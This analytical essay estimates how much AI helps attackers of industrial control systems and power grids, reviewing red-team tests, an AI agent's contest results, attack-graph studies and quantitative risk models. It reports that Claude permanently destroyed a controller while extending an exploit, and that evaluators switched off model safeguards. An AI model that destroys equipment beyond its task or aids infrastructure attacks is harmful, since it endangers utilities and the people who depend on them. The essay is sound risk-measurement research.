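Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. In the Frenos planning test, three of ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best American model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%. Sabin reports 36.2% for the best foreign one. If Frenos divided its 2,520 attempts evenly, each model had 252, enough to rule out chance as the cause of such large gaps. An estimate of how much AI helps could therefore vary seventeenfold with the model tested. The researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and one of Frenos' founders thought a better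 one might have raised the scores.

### A test in which AI may have slowed an expert down

In September 2026 Forescout published a test with a much less impressive result. Its researchers already had a working attack on one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. A researcher worked with Claude, which had access to analysis software and the actual device. The researcher began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and switched to Opus 4.6 after several failed sessions.

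The adaptation eventually worked. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Neither figure includes the earlier work. The researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends, supply technical context and correct false leads. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed the researcher's help to focus on "what to exploit and how".

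Forescout conceded that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. If the job would have taken six hours without AI, for example, instead of the 8.5 it took with AI, the uplift in time is 6/8.5, or about 0.7, meaning AI would have slowed the work. But Forescout measured only the work done with AI, so its concession is an expert judgement.

We can at least calculate how long the unaided work would have to take for AI to save money. Suppose the researcher's time cost $100 an hour and they had to attend the whole session. The final stage then cost about $1,390, including model fees, so AI was cheaper only if the researcher would have needed more than about 14 hours alone. If the researcher had to attend only half of the session, the total falls to about $960 and the break-even point to just under 10 hours.

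The test didn't include any beginners, and its result can't be applied to them because they couldn't have corrected Claude's errors. A beginner would most likely have failed both with and without AI. The test therefore gives no reason to think that AI had turned beginners into PLC specialists.

A slow start also does not rule out saving time later. Once the researcher and Claude had solved the main problem, Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. That would help an attacker with many identical targets, but one who faced a different device each time might have to repeat most of the initial work.

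Claude also permanently destroyed the controller while trying to extend the attack. That would be a serious failure for an attacker who wanted lasting control, but someone who only wanted to cause damage might consider it a success.

A stronger model than Opus 4.6 was available. In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. A repeat with a newer model could well give a better result, and the repeat would be much more informative if a second, equally skilled researcher did the task alone.

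### An AI agent against a thousand teams

Competitions allow a more direct comparison with humans, because people and AI face the same tasks at the same time. In October 2025, Dragos held a 48-hour OT competition with more than 1,000 teams. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their company's AI agent, CAI, finished sixth. It briefly led after seven hours and had solved 32 of 34 challenges when they stopped it after 24 hours.

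They report that the agent collected its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams. That figure is based on the average of the teams' points per hour. The table instead shows the human times divided by the agent's at four milestones, so a ratio above 1 means the agent was faster.

| Points | Agent (hours) | Average of top five teams (hours) | Ratio | Fastest of the five (hours) | Ratio |
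|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 3.45 | 2.42 | 0.7 | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.42 | 9.28 | 1.7 | 5.59 | 1.03 |
| 15,000 | 8.57 | 22.25 | 2.6 | 9.28 | 1.1 |

The same contest can thus show that the agent took either twice as long as people or less than half as long. The gap at 15,000 points was probably large partly because people slept. The fastest human team at each milestone was never far behind the agent, and at the first two it was well ahead.

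None of these ratios measures uplift, because the competition results give elapsed times, not hours of work per person. People also helped the agent by fetching the challenges, submitting the answers and giving it occasional hints, and it took every official hint. The scores in the comparison leave out the point deductions for hints.

The human teams in Dragos' contest may have used AI too. According to PNNL, Willis, who competed in the finals of the 2025 DEF CON hacking contest, observed that every team there used AI. If the teams in Dragos' contest did the same, the ranking compares different ways of using AI.

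Most of the challenges involved examining files, network recordings and traces of past intrusions, which defenders need to do at least as much as attackers. No challenge required a team to stay hidden in a plant or to produce a chosen physical effect. Human teams solved only one challenge that the agent didn't. It was worth 1,000 points, the most on offer, and only the three best teams solved it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for the company that makes the agent, but they acknowledge that contests differ from real operations because every puzzle in a contest has a known solution.

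### The Ukraine blackout as a test case

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and the defence company Lockheed Martin have also used a historical attack as the test. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026), Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues rebuilt the 2015 attack in Ukraine as a model network. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial, error and reward, to find promising sequences of attack steps. A separate mathematical model estimated how likely each step was to succeed and how much harm it could do.

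The team reports that both methods found the same routes as the real attackers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers limited the software to techniques already associated with Sandworm, the group blamed for the attack, and rewarded it for effects like those the attackers had sought.

Such a restriction can make a random match much more likely. Suppose the attackers used 8 techniques from a catalogue of 200. A random choice from the whole catalogue would match one of the 8 4% of the time. If the software may choose only from a list of 20 that includes all 8, a random choice would match 40% of the time.

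The network was also partly based on assumptions. The Ukrainian company never published its configuration, so the researchers assumed a simplified layout and combined equipment from the period with newer equipment. They had no data on whether the links between connected parts worked, so they assumed that all of them did. The software selected steps in a mathematical model and did not attack running computers. Herttuainen and colleagues write that their method speeds up security assessments "by orders of magnitude", but they didn't time anyone doing the same assessment by hand.

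### Replaying a past attack with and without AI

A better use of a historical case would be to rebuild it in a working cyber range and have people attack it, some with AI and some without. This could combine the two kinds of evidence, since the original attack provides a realistic objective and a known outcome, and the replay measures how many hours the attack takes. The thesis *CTI-driven cyber range scenario* (2026) provides a method for rebuilding the attack. Using Triton as its example, it reconstructs the attack stage by stage from threat intelligence, derives a range from that reconstruction and produces a scenario that people can carry out by hand.

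FrostyGoop would be a good candidate for a replay because the attackers used a common industrial protocol and aimed for a simple result, cutting off the heating. Stuxnet would be a poor candidate because a convincing replay would need centrifuges containing uranium gas, or a simulation good enough to replace them.

Organisers of a controlled test would pair participants by skill and randomly choose one person in each pair to use AI, as in the penetration-testing study *Beyond Automation*. Both groups would have the same starting access, objective and time limit. Other problems would need separate controls.

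| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| People without AI use it secretly | Provide monitored computers and block AI services, including AI answers in search engines |
| The AI group gets better ordinary tools | Give both groups the same software, manuals and web search |
| Some people run out of time | Count their hours as unfinished attempts instead of dropping them |
| Nobody is defending the network | Add defenders who don't know which group they face |
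| Judges favour one group | Let a simulation of the heating system decide whether homes went cold |
| Practice makes a second attempt easier | Use each person once, or use two different scenarios in random order |

The number of participants needed depends on how much completion times vary among equally skilled people. If about two thirds of them finish within a factor of 2.2 of the typical time, in either direction, detecting a twofold uplift with 80% probability would take about 21 people in each group, close to the size of that study. Detecting a 1.5-fold uplift would take about 62 in each. If an attempt lasts 100 hours, the smaller trial needs 4,200 hours of work, so organisers might prefer to replay one stage at a time.

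The trial could also measure whether AI supplies process knowledge, which Help Net Security describes as the scarce ingredient in destructive attacks. Half the people in each group would receive a briefing from a heating engineer. If, for example, AI raised the chance of producing the intended effect from 5% to 25% for people without the briefing, but only from 40% to 50% for people with it, AI would be replacing part of the engineer's knowledge. People with only the briefing would still do better than people with only AI.

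Organisers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, which is sensible when the aim is to find out what a model can do, but an attacker who uses the public version may face refusals. During the Dragos competition, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused some tasks even though they had explained it was a contest. A third group, using a model with its safeguards on, would show how much refusals slow attackers down.

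A replay still leaves out the waiting, spying and hiding that filled much of the original operation, but the historical record can put bounds on how much this changes the uplift. Suppose replaying the FrostyGoop attack takes 300 hours without AI and 75 with it, an uplift of 4. The original took at most about 6,900 hours of work if the group had no more than five members and did all its work in the 280 days, so the replay could be missing up to about 6,600 hours. The uplift for the whole operation would be 4 if nothing was missing, and 6,900/6,675, or about 1.03, if all 6,600 hours were missing and AI didn't speed up any of that work.

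That range assumes that AI speeds up the missing work by no more than a factor of 4 and doesn't slow it down. The range is wide because the historical limit is loose. If investigators could show that the group had worked at most 600 hours, the lower end would rise to 600/375, or 1.6. Combining the historical case with the trial would then give a narrower range than either could alone.

### When the model has already read the report

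A model that does well in a replay may be remembering how the original attack went. Investigators have published detailed accounts of the Ukraine and Triton attacks, and language models are trained on large amounts of public text. Industrial security specialists who take part will probably also know the 2015 blackout well, so organisers should ask participants what they have read about the case before assigning them to groups.

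Asking the model about the attack is less reliable. If it can describe unusual details without web access, its training data clearly covered the case. A wrong answer doesn't rule this out, because the model might produce more details when given a network that resembles the one attacked.

A stronger check is to run two versions of the replay. One follows the published case closely, while the other has a different layout and requires a different route to the same effect. In an invented example, the close version takes 200 hours without AI and 50 with it, a fourfold uplift. The altered version takes 240 hours without AI and 120 with it, a twofold uplift. The times without AI suggest that the altered version is about 20% harder. The uplift also halved, which suggests that about half of the fourfold uplift came from the AI remembering the case.

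It would be wrong to remove everything the model learned from past attacks, because a real attacker would also benefit from general lessons that carry over to new victims, such as which kinds of equipment tend to be poorly protected. But knowing the layout of one company's network in 2015 could save an attacker days in a faithful replay without helping against new victims.

Organisers could also avoid this problem by using a recent case. A model whose training data ended before CERT Polska's report of August 2026 can't have learned the details of the attack on the smaller Polish plant from that report. Organisers would have to block web access, check for earlier leaks and run the trial soon, because later models' training data will probably include the report. They could also ask investigators for an unpublished case. Every model and participant would then start without prior knowledge of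 it, but outsiders couldn't check how closely the replay matches what happened.

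## Expert estimates and risk models built on past attacks

Until someone runs a replay of that kind, analysts who need a figure for uplift have to estimate it. Earlier analysts mostly used past attacks qualitatively, as Cary and Cebul did in their 2020 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The Lviv attack probably exceeded their figure of seven months for the longest time on target. Their point that an attack built for one factory needs changes to work at another has held up better. But the need for changes matters less where many sites use the same equipment, and Forescout's test suggests that adapting an attack takes less effort with repetition.

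Observations like these can't tell a regulator how much harm AI adds. For that, analysts have turned to models that multiply estimated numbers.

### From attackers to dollars

The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which a team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published in December 2025. In it, Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of attack, two of them on infrastructure. For each kind they calculate

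expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

They make this calculation first for attackers who get negligible help from AI, then for attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and then for attackers whose AI can do every task in two standard tests of hacking skill. Uplift in total harm is the second or third result divided by the first.

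The baseline comes from case studies, government and police reports, security companies' statistics and the judgement of a specialist who reviewed each model. Most of the statistics cover the last two or three years, which the team considers early enough to exclude widespread use of AI by attackers. The team assumes that any AI those attackers had could not solve even the easiest of its test tasks. This assumption is slightly too strict, because GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of the tests in May 2024, so the baseline may include a little help from AI.

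To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team divides it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving through it. Every step in a model has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded.

The paper includes a full baseline for only one scenario, a ransomware gang attacking small and medium-sized companies. The attack has nine uncertain steps, whose most likely chances of success range from 50% to 90%. Multiplied together, these give each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, the total harm is about $102 million a year.

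Murray and colleagues could check this result against other data. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. At that income per person, all the gangs they believe exist would collect about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments that one company traced for 2024. Nobody can run the same check on sabotage by states, because the saboteurs' income doesn't come from their attacks.

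The inputs are still very uncertain, so the team gives each step a low, a most likely and a high value. The chance of success would be about 0.1% if every step took its low value and about 43% if every step took its high value. Both extremes are very unlikely, because the estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction. The team therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

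With the AI of October 2025, the most likely total for this scenario is $103 million a year, and 90% of the simulated totals fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With AI that can do every test task, the most likely total rises to $196 million. Better AI therefore roughly doubles the most likely harm, while the upper end of the October 2025 range is about 200 times the lower end.

### Two attacks on the American grid

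Both infrastructure scenarios involve attackers at OC4, the level of leading state agencies. The attackers break into an electricity company's office network, cross into the control systems and wait for a crisis before cutting off the power.

| | Smaller utility | Larger utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7–9 million |
| Yearly revenue | $1–2 billion | $20–25 billion |
| Intended effect | Tens of thousands lose power for hours or days | About 1 million lose power |

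Murray and colleagues cite a different past operation as the precedent for each part of the attack. The precedent for entering through remote access is the 2021 criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. The precedent for crossing from office to control networks is Dragonfly 2.0, a campaign against Western energy companies that became public in 2017. The precedent for the sabotage is Industroyer2. In the scenario for the smaller utility, Murray and colleagues also name Sandworm and groups from North Korea, China and Iran as possible attackers.

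None of the three operations cut off anyone's electricity. Colonial's managers shut the pipeline themselves after ransomware hit their office computers, Dragonfly 2.0 is known for gathering information, and defenders foiled Industroyer2. Sandworm has caused power cuts, but even the 2015 attack cut power to only 225,000 customers, less than a quarter of the number in the larger scenario. The precedents are good evidence that each part of the attack is possible. But the formula requires the probability that attackers who complete one step will also complete the next, which can't be estimated from three operations by three different groups.

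The record as a whole constrains these models only through the rate of successful attacks. Six of the eight famous cases had a physical effect, which makes 0.4 successes a year over fifteen years. That rate could equally result from four groups that each make one attempt a year with a 10% chance of success, or from two groups that each make one attempt every four years with an 80% chance. By making attacks more reliable, AI could multiply the number of successes by up to 10 in the first case but by at most 1.25 in the second.

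Both of Murray and colleagues' infrastructure scenarios show some uplift with the AI of October 2025. As AI improves further, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grows relative to the number targeting small ones, which might mean that AI helps attackers take on bigger victims. But the number of successful attacks grows less against large utilities than against small ones. The team concludes that it needs to model this question more directly.

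Murray and colleagues left out scenarios they considered unrealistic. Their example is amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which many people worry about. Amateurs can't carry out the attacks in the table, but hackers with little skill have burst water pipes in Denmark and derailed trams in Poland. If AI mainly helps people like them, a model that includes only state agencies will miss most of the uplift.

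### Real experts and simulated ones

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists. The SaferAI team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

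These nine people worked only on the scenario of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, including both attacks on the grid, the team used language models as simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. None was an industrial engineer or a power grid specialist, although grid attacks differ from other hacking in that they require knowledge of the industrial process. One human expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

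Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these quantities widens the gap, since two estimates that are each 70% lower give a product that is 91% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

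If the simulated experts were as cautious about power grids as they were about ransomware, the infrastructure results would be far lower than human experts would have predicted. No human panel estimated the infrastructure scenarios, so nobody knows whether this is the case. The human experts may also have been wrong about ransomware.

The simulated estimates imply that AI reduces the expected harm in two other scenarios, espionage by a top state agency and ransomware against large companies. Some of the simulated experts' reasons make sense, such as that an unreliable tool can mislead a skilled team. But part of the reduction is an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline harm has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being $101 million, for an average of $11 million. An expert who thinks AI changes nothing,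 but forgets the unlikely disaster and answers "$1 million", cuts the average by 91%. The same mistake could have lowered the estimated uplift in the infrastructure scenarios without making it negative.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and call the use of simulated experts experimental. They think the results can still help rank risks and show the direction of change. That is reasonable for ransomware, where they could check the results against human estimates and income data. For the grid scenarios, even the ranking relies on simulated experts that nobody has tested on industrial attacks.

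### Test scores in place of attacking skill

The experts looked at a task from one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench, and estimated what attackers could do with AI that could solve it. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Because the estimates are tied to tasks rather than to a particular AI model, the team can update its results whenever a new model is tested, without asking the experts again.

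It also requires a rough conversion. The best system on BountyBench had found 5 of 47 flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those, along with three much harder ones. Neither test involves industrial equipment, so the link from a score to a power cut depends entirely on the experts' judgement.

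*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) excluded Cybench from its analysis because AI already scored about 93% on it. Within seven months, AI had almost reached the Cybench performance that the SaferAI team had modelled as a future scenario, but it was still far from solving BountyBench.

One reason behind the grid estimates is also out of date. For the larger utility, the simulated experts consistently wrote that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite a project in which AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Finding flaws in public code is easier than attacking a utility, but anyone repeating the estimates today could no longer give that reason and would probably estimate a higher uplift.

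### Missing failures and attacks without precedent

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is weak. Failed attacks can stay hidden, victims may not report attacks, and they lack figures for how often each step succeeds for each type of attacker and defender. Published statistics also disagree, even for a crime as common as ransomware. The team found sources that put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, and another that put it at 56% or more.

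The team's remedies are wide ranges and a review by a specialist. The review may add less than it seems to because, as the team points out, a reviewer who sees a finished model tends to accept its numbers. The team suggests that future work use private data, such as the incident records that Google and its security company Mandiant hold.

Attacks with no precedent are a separate problem. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline then has no attackers and no attempts, so an analyst cannot estimate AI's effect by multiplying it. The analyst has to choose the number of attackers and attempts with AI directly, which Murray and colleagues describe as a different task from estimating a relative change. They say their method does not work at all for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

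Their models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm. The second matters more over time, because utilities can use AI too.

### A baseline worked backwards from $500 billion

Anterola and colleagues do publish numbers for infrastructure. They compare the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards by converting each one into expected yearly harm. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide this sum among ten kinds of attack, including the disruption of critical infrastructure.

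| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 60 | 1.2 (2% of 60) |
| Chance of success | 10% | 0.2% |
| Damage per success | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected harm a year | $18 billion | $7.2 million |

The paper rounds the last figure to $0.01 billion. It assumes that anyone can use an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a public service. All ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion, so attacks on infrastructure contribute about 0.01% of the total.

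The outside estimate supports only the $500 billion figure. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values themselves, and adjusted the ten kinds of attack so that their baseline harm would add up to that figure. They call the values illustrative and say that nobody should use them for decisions about releasing a model unless the values have been independently checked.

The infrastructure baseline doesn't fit the historical record. Sixty attempts a year with a 10% chance of success would mean six successful attacks a year, each causing $3 billion of damage, somewhat more than the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown cost the British economy. At that rate, there would have been 90 such attacks in the fifteen years that produced the eight famous cases. Dozens of multi-billion-dollar disruptions would be hard to hide, even though many small attacks stay hidden. The $500 billion also includes what organisations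 spend on defence, not just damage from attacks.

A table of attack steps in the paper's appendix gives a 0.4% chance of success for strategic attacks by the most capable attackers. The paper presents the table as an illustration and doesn't use it for the totals. With 0.4% instead of 10%, the infrastructure baseline would fall from $18 billion to about $0.7 billion.

The figure for AI's contribution is tiny because Anterola and colleagues count only additional attempts, most of which they expect to come from less skilled people who will fail. They assume the existing 60 attempts are no more likely to succeed with AI, because such operations need rare access, long concealment and strategic intent, which they don't expect the model to help much with. If AI raised those attempts' chance of success from 10% to 11%, the added harm would be $1.8 billion a year, 250 times their figure.

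Their sensitivity test doesn't examine this assumption. It recalculates the results with worldwide baselines of $100 billion and $1 trillion, which multiplies the harm from every kind of attack by the same factor. The total harm added by AI changes from $67.9 billion to $13.6 billion with the lower baseline and $135.8 billion with the higher one. The added harm from infrastructure attacks would change from $7.2 million to $1.4 million and $14.4 million. A proper test for infrastructure would vary the number of attempts and the chance of success separately, and allow for AI helping attackers who are already active.

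### Relative and absolute uplift

The test does illustrate why it matters whether uplift in expected harm is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the baseline harm is *B* and AI multiplies it by *m*, the relative uplift is *m* and the absolute uplift (the added harm) is *B*(*m* − 1).

In an invented example, two analysts agree that AI doubles the number of attempted attacks on water utilities and raises their chance of success from 10% to 15%, which triples the expected harm. They also agree that a successful attack costs $100 million. But one believes there are 5 attempts a year without AI, and the other believes there are 50.

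| Attempts a year without AI | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 million | $150 million | 3 | $100 million |
| 50 | $500 million | $1.5 billion | 3 | $1 billion |

If a regulator requires extra safeguards for any AI model that more than doubles the expected harm, both analysts will say this model needs them. If the regulator instead sets the limit at $500 million of added harm a year, they will disagree, even though they have the same opinion of the AI. They differ only on how many attacks there were before, which is the quantity the historical record measures worst.

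A relative threshold is therefore easier to apply when the baseline is poor, but it can direct attention to the wrong risks. An AI model that raises the harm from one kind of attack from $1 million to $3 million a year would exceed the threshold, while one that adds 10% to a baseline of $18 billion would not, although it causes $1.8 billion of extra harm.

Relative uplift is also independent of the baseline only if the multiplier comes from a separate source, such as a controlled test. If an analyst instead directly estimates 15 attempts a year with AI, the ratio is 3 if the baseline is 5 attempts and 0.3 if it is 50. Similarly, in the SaferAI study, one of the nine experts gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

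The chance of success also can't exceed 100%, so the higher it is without AI, the less AI can multiply it. In the ransomware model, the last technical step already succeeds 80% of the time without AI, so uplift at that step can't exceed a factor of 1.25. An analyst who sets the baseline chance too high will therefore understate how much AI could help.

Absolute thresholds can still work when the result is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on advanced AI. The law applies it to property damage from a single incident, while they apply it to a year's expected harm, so it is only a rough reference. Under their other assumptions, public access to the model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year unless the worldwide baseline is below about $7.4 billion, which is far below the low end of its range. A tenfold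 error would not change that conclusion.

The choice of baseline would change how strong the company's safeguards have to be. To bring the added harm down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to 1.5% of what a public service gives them. The target would be 7.4% with the low baseline and 0.7% with the high one. A safeguard that leaves attackers with 3% would meet the target only if the low baseline is right.

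AI companies have mostly avoided these problems by not giving numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold is absolute but has no number, so two people whose baselines differ tenfold can't tell whether they disagree about it.

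### Whether to publish uncertain numbers

In a companion paper on their method, Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and damage hardly changes the next year, the model clearly needs revision, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is compatible with almost any outcome. Numbers also make it possible to set limits, as aviation regulators do when they require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

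Aviation is a weak comparison for attacks on infrastructure because aircraft fly millions of hours a year, while the famous attacks occurred about once every two years. Even a doubling of the attack rate could easily go unnoticed for several years, so a wrong model of such attacks could go uncorrected for a long time.

Published numbers help experts see where they disagree, which is the main reason the SaferAI team gives for publishing its estimates. Because Anterola and colleagues published the 60 attempts and the 10% chance, for example, readers can see that the baseline implies six $3 billion attacks a year. If they had written only that the risk to infrastructure was high and AI's contribution small, nobody could have checked either statement.

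The main argument against publishing the estimates concerns how people will use them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that poorly presented estimates can encourage "premature closure around simplified risk scores". It also notes that one risk may consist of many interacting scenarios, none of which dominates. A single figure for attacks on the grid would combine brief power cuts with damage that takes months to repair, though the two need different defences.

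Estimates also get reused for attacks they don't fit. Anterola and colleagues used the chances of success for each step of the SaferAI ransomware model to illustrate a different attack, the takeover of a company's whole network. They explained that the values were placeholders and kept them out of their totals. Later users may be less careful, and when several papers repeat an estimate, readers can easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

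One compromise is to publish broad bands instead of exact figures. Murray and colleagues describe a scale, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which each step spans orders of magnitude. Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they also hide the inputs that let readers find errors. Nor would they have settled the infrastructure baseline, since $18 billion and $0.7 billion differ by more than a factor of ten. It is more useful to publish every input with its range and source, and to keep the baseline separate from AI's multiplier. If investigators later find out how often such attacks fail, others can then correct the baseline without estimating AI's effect again.
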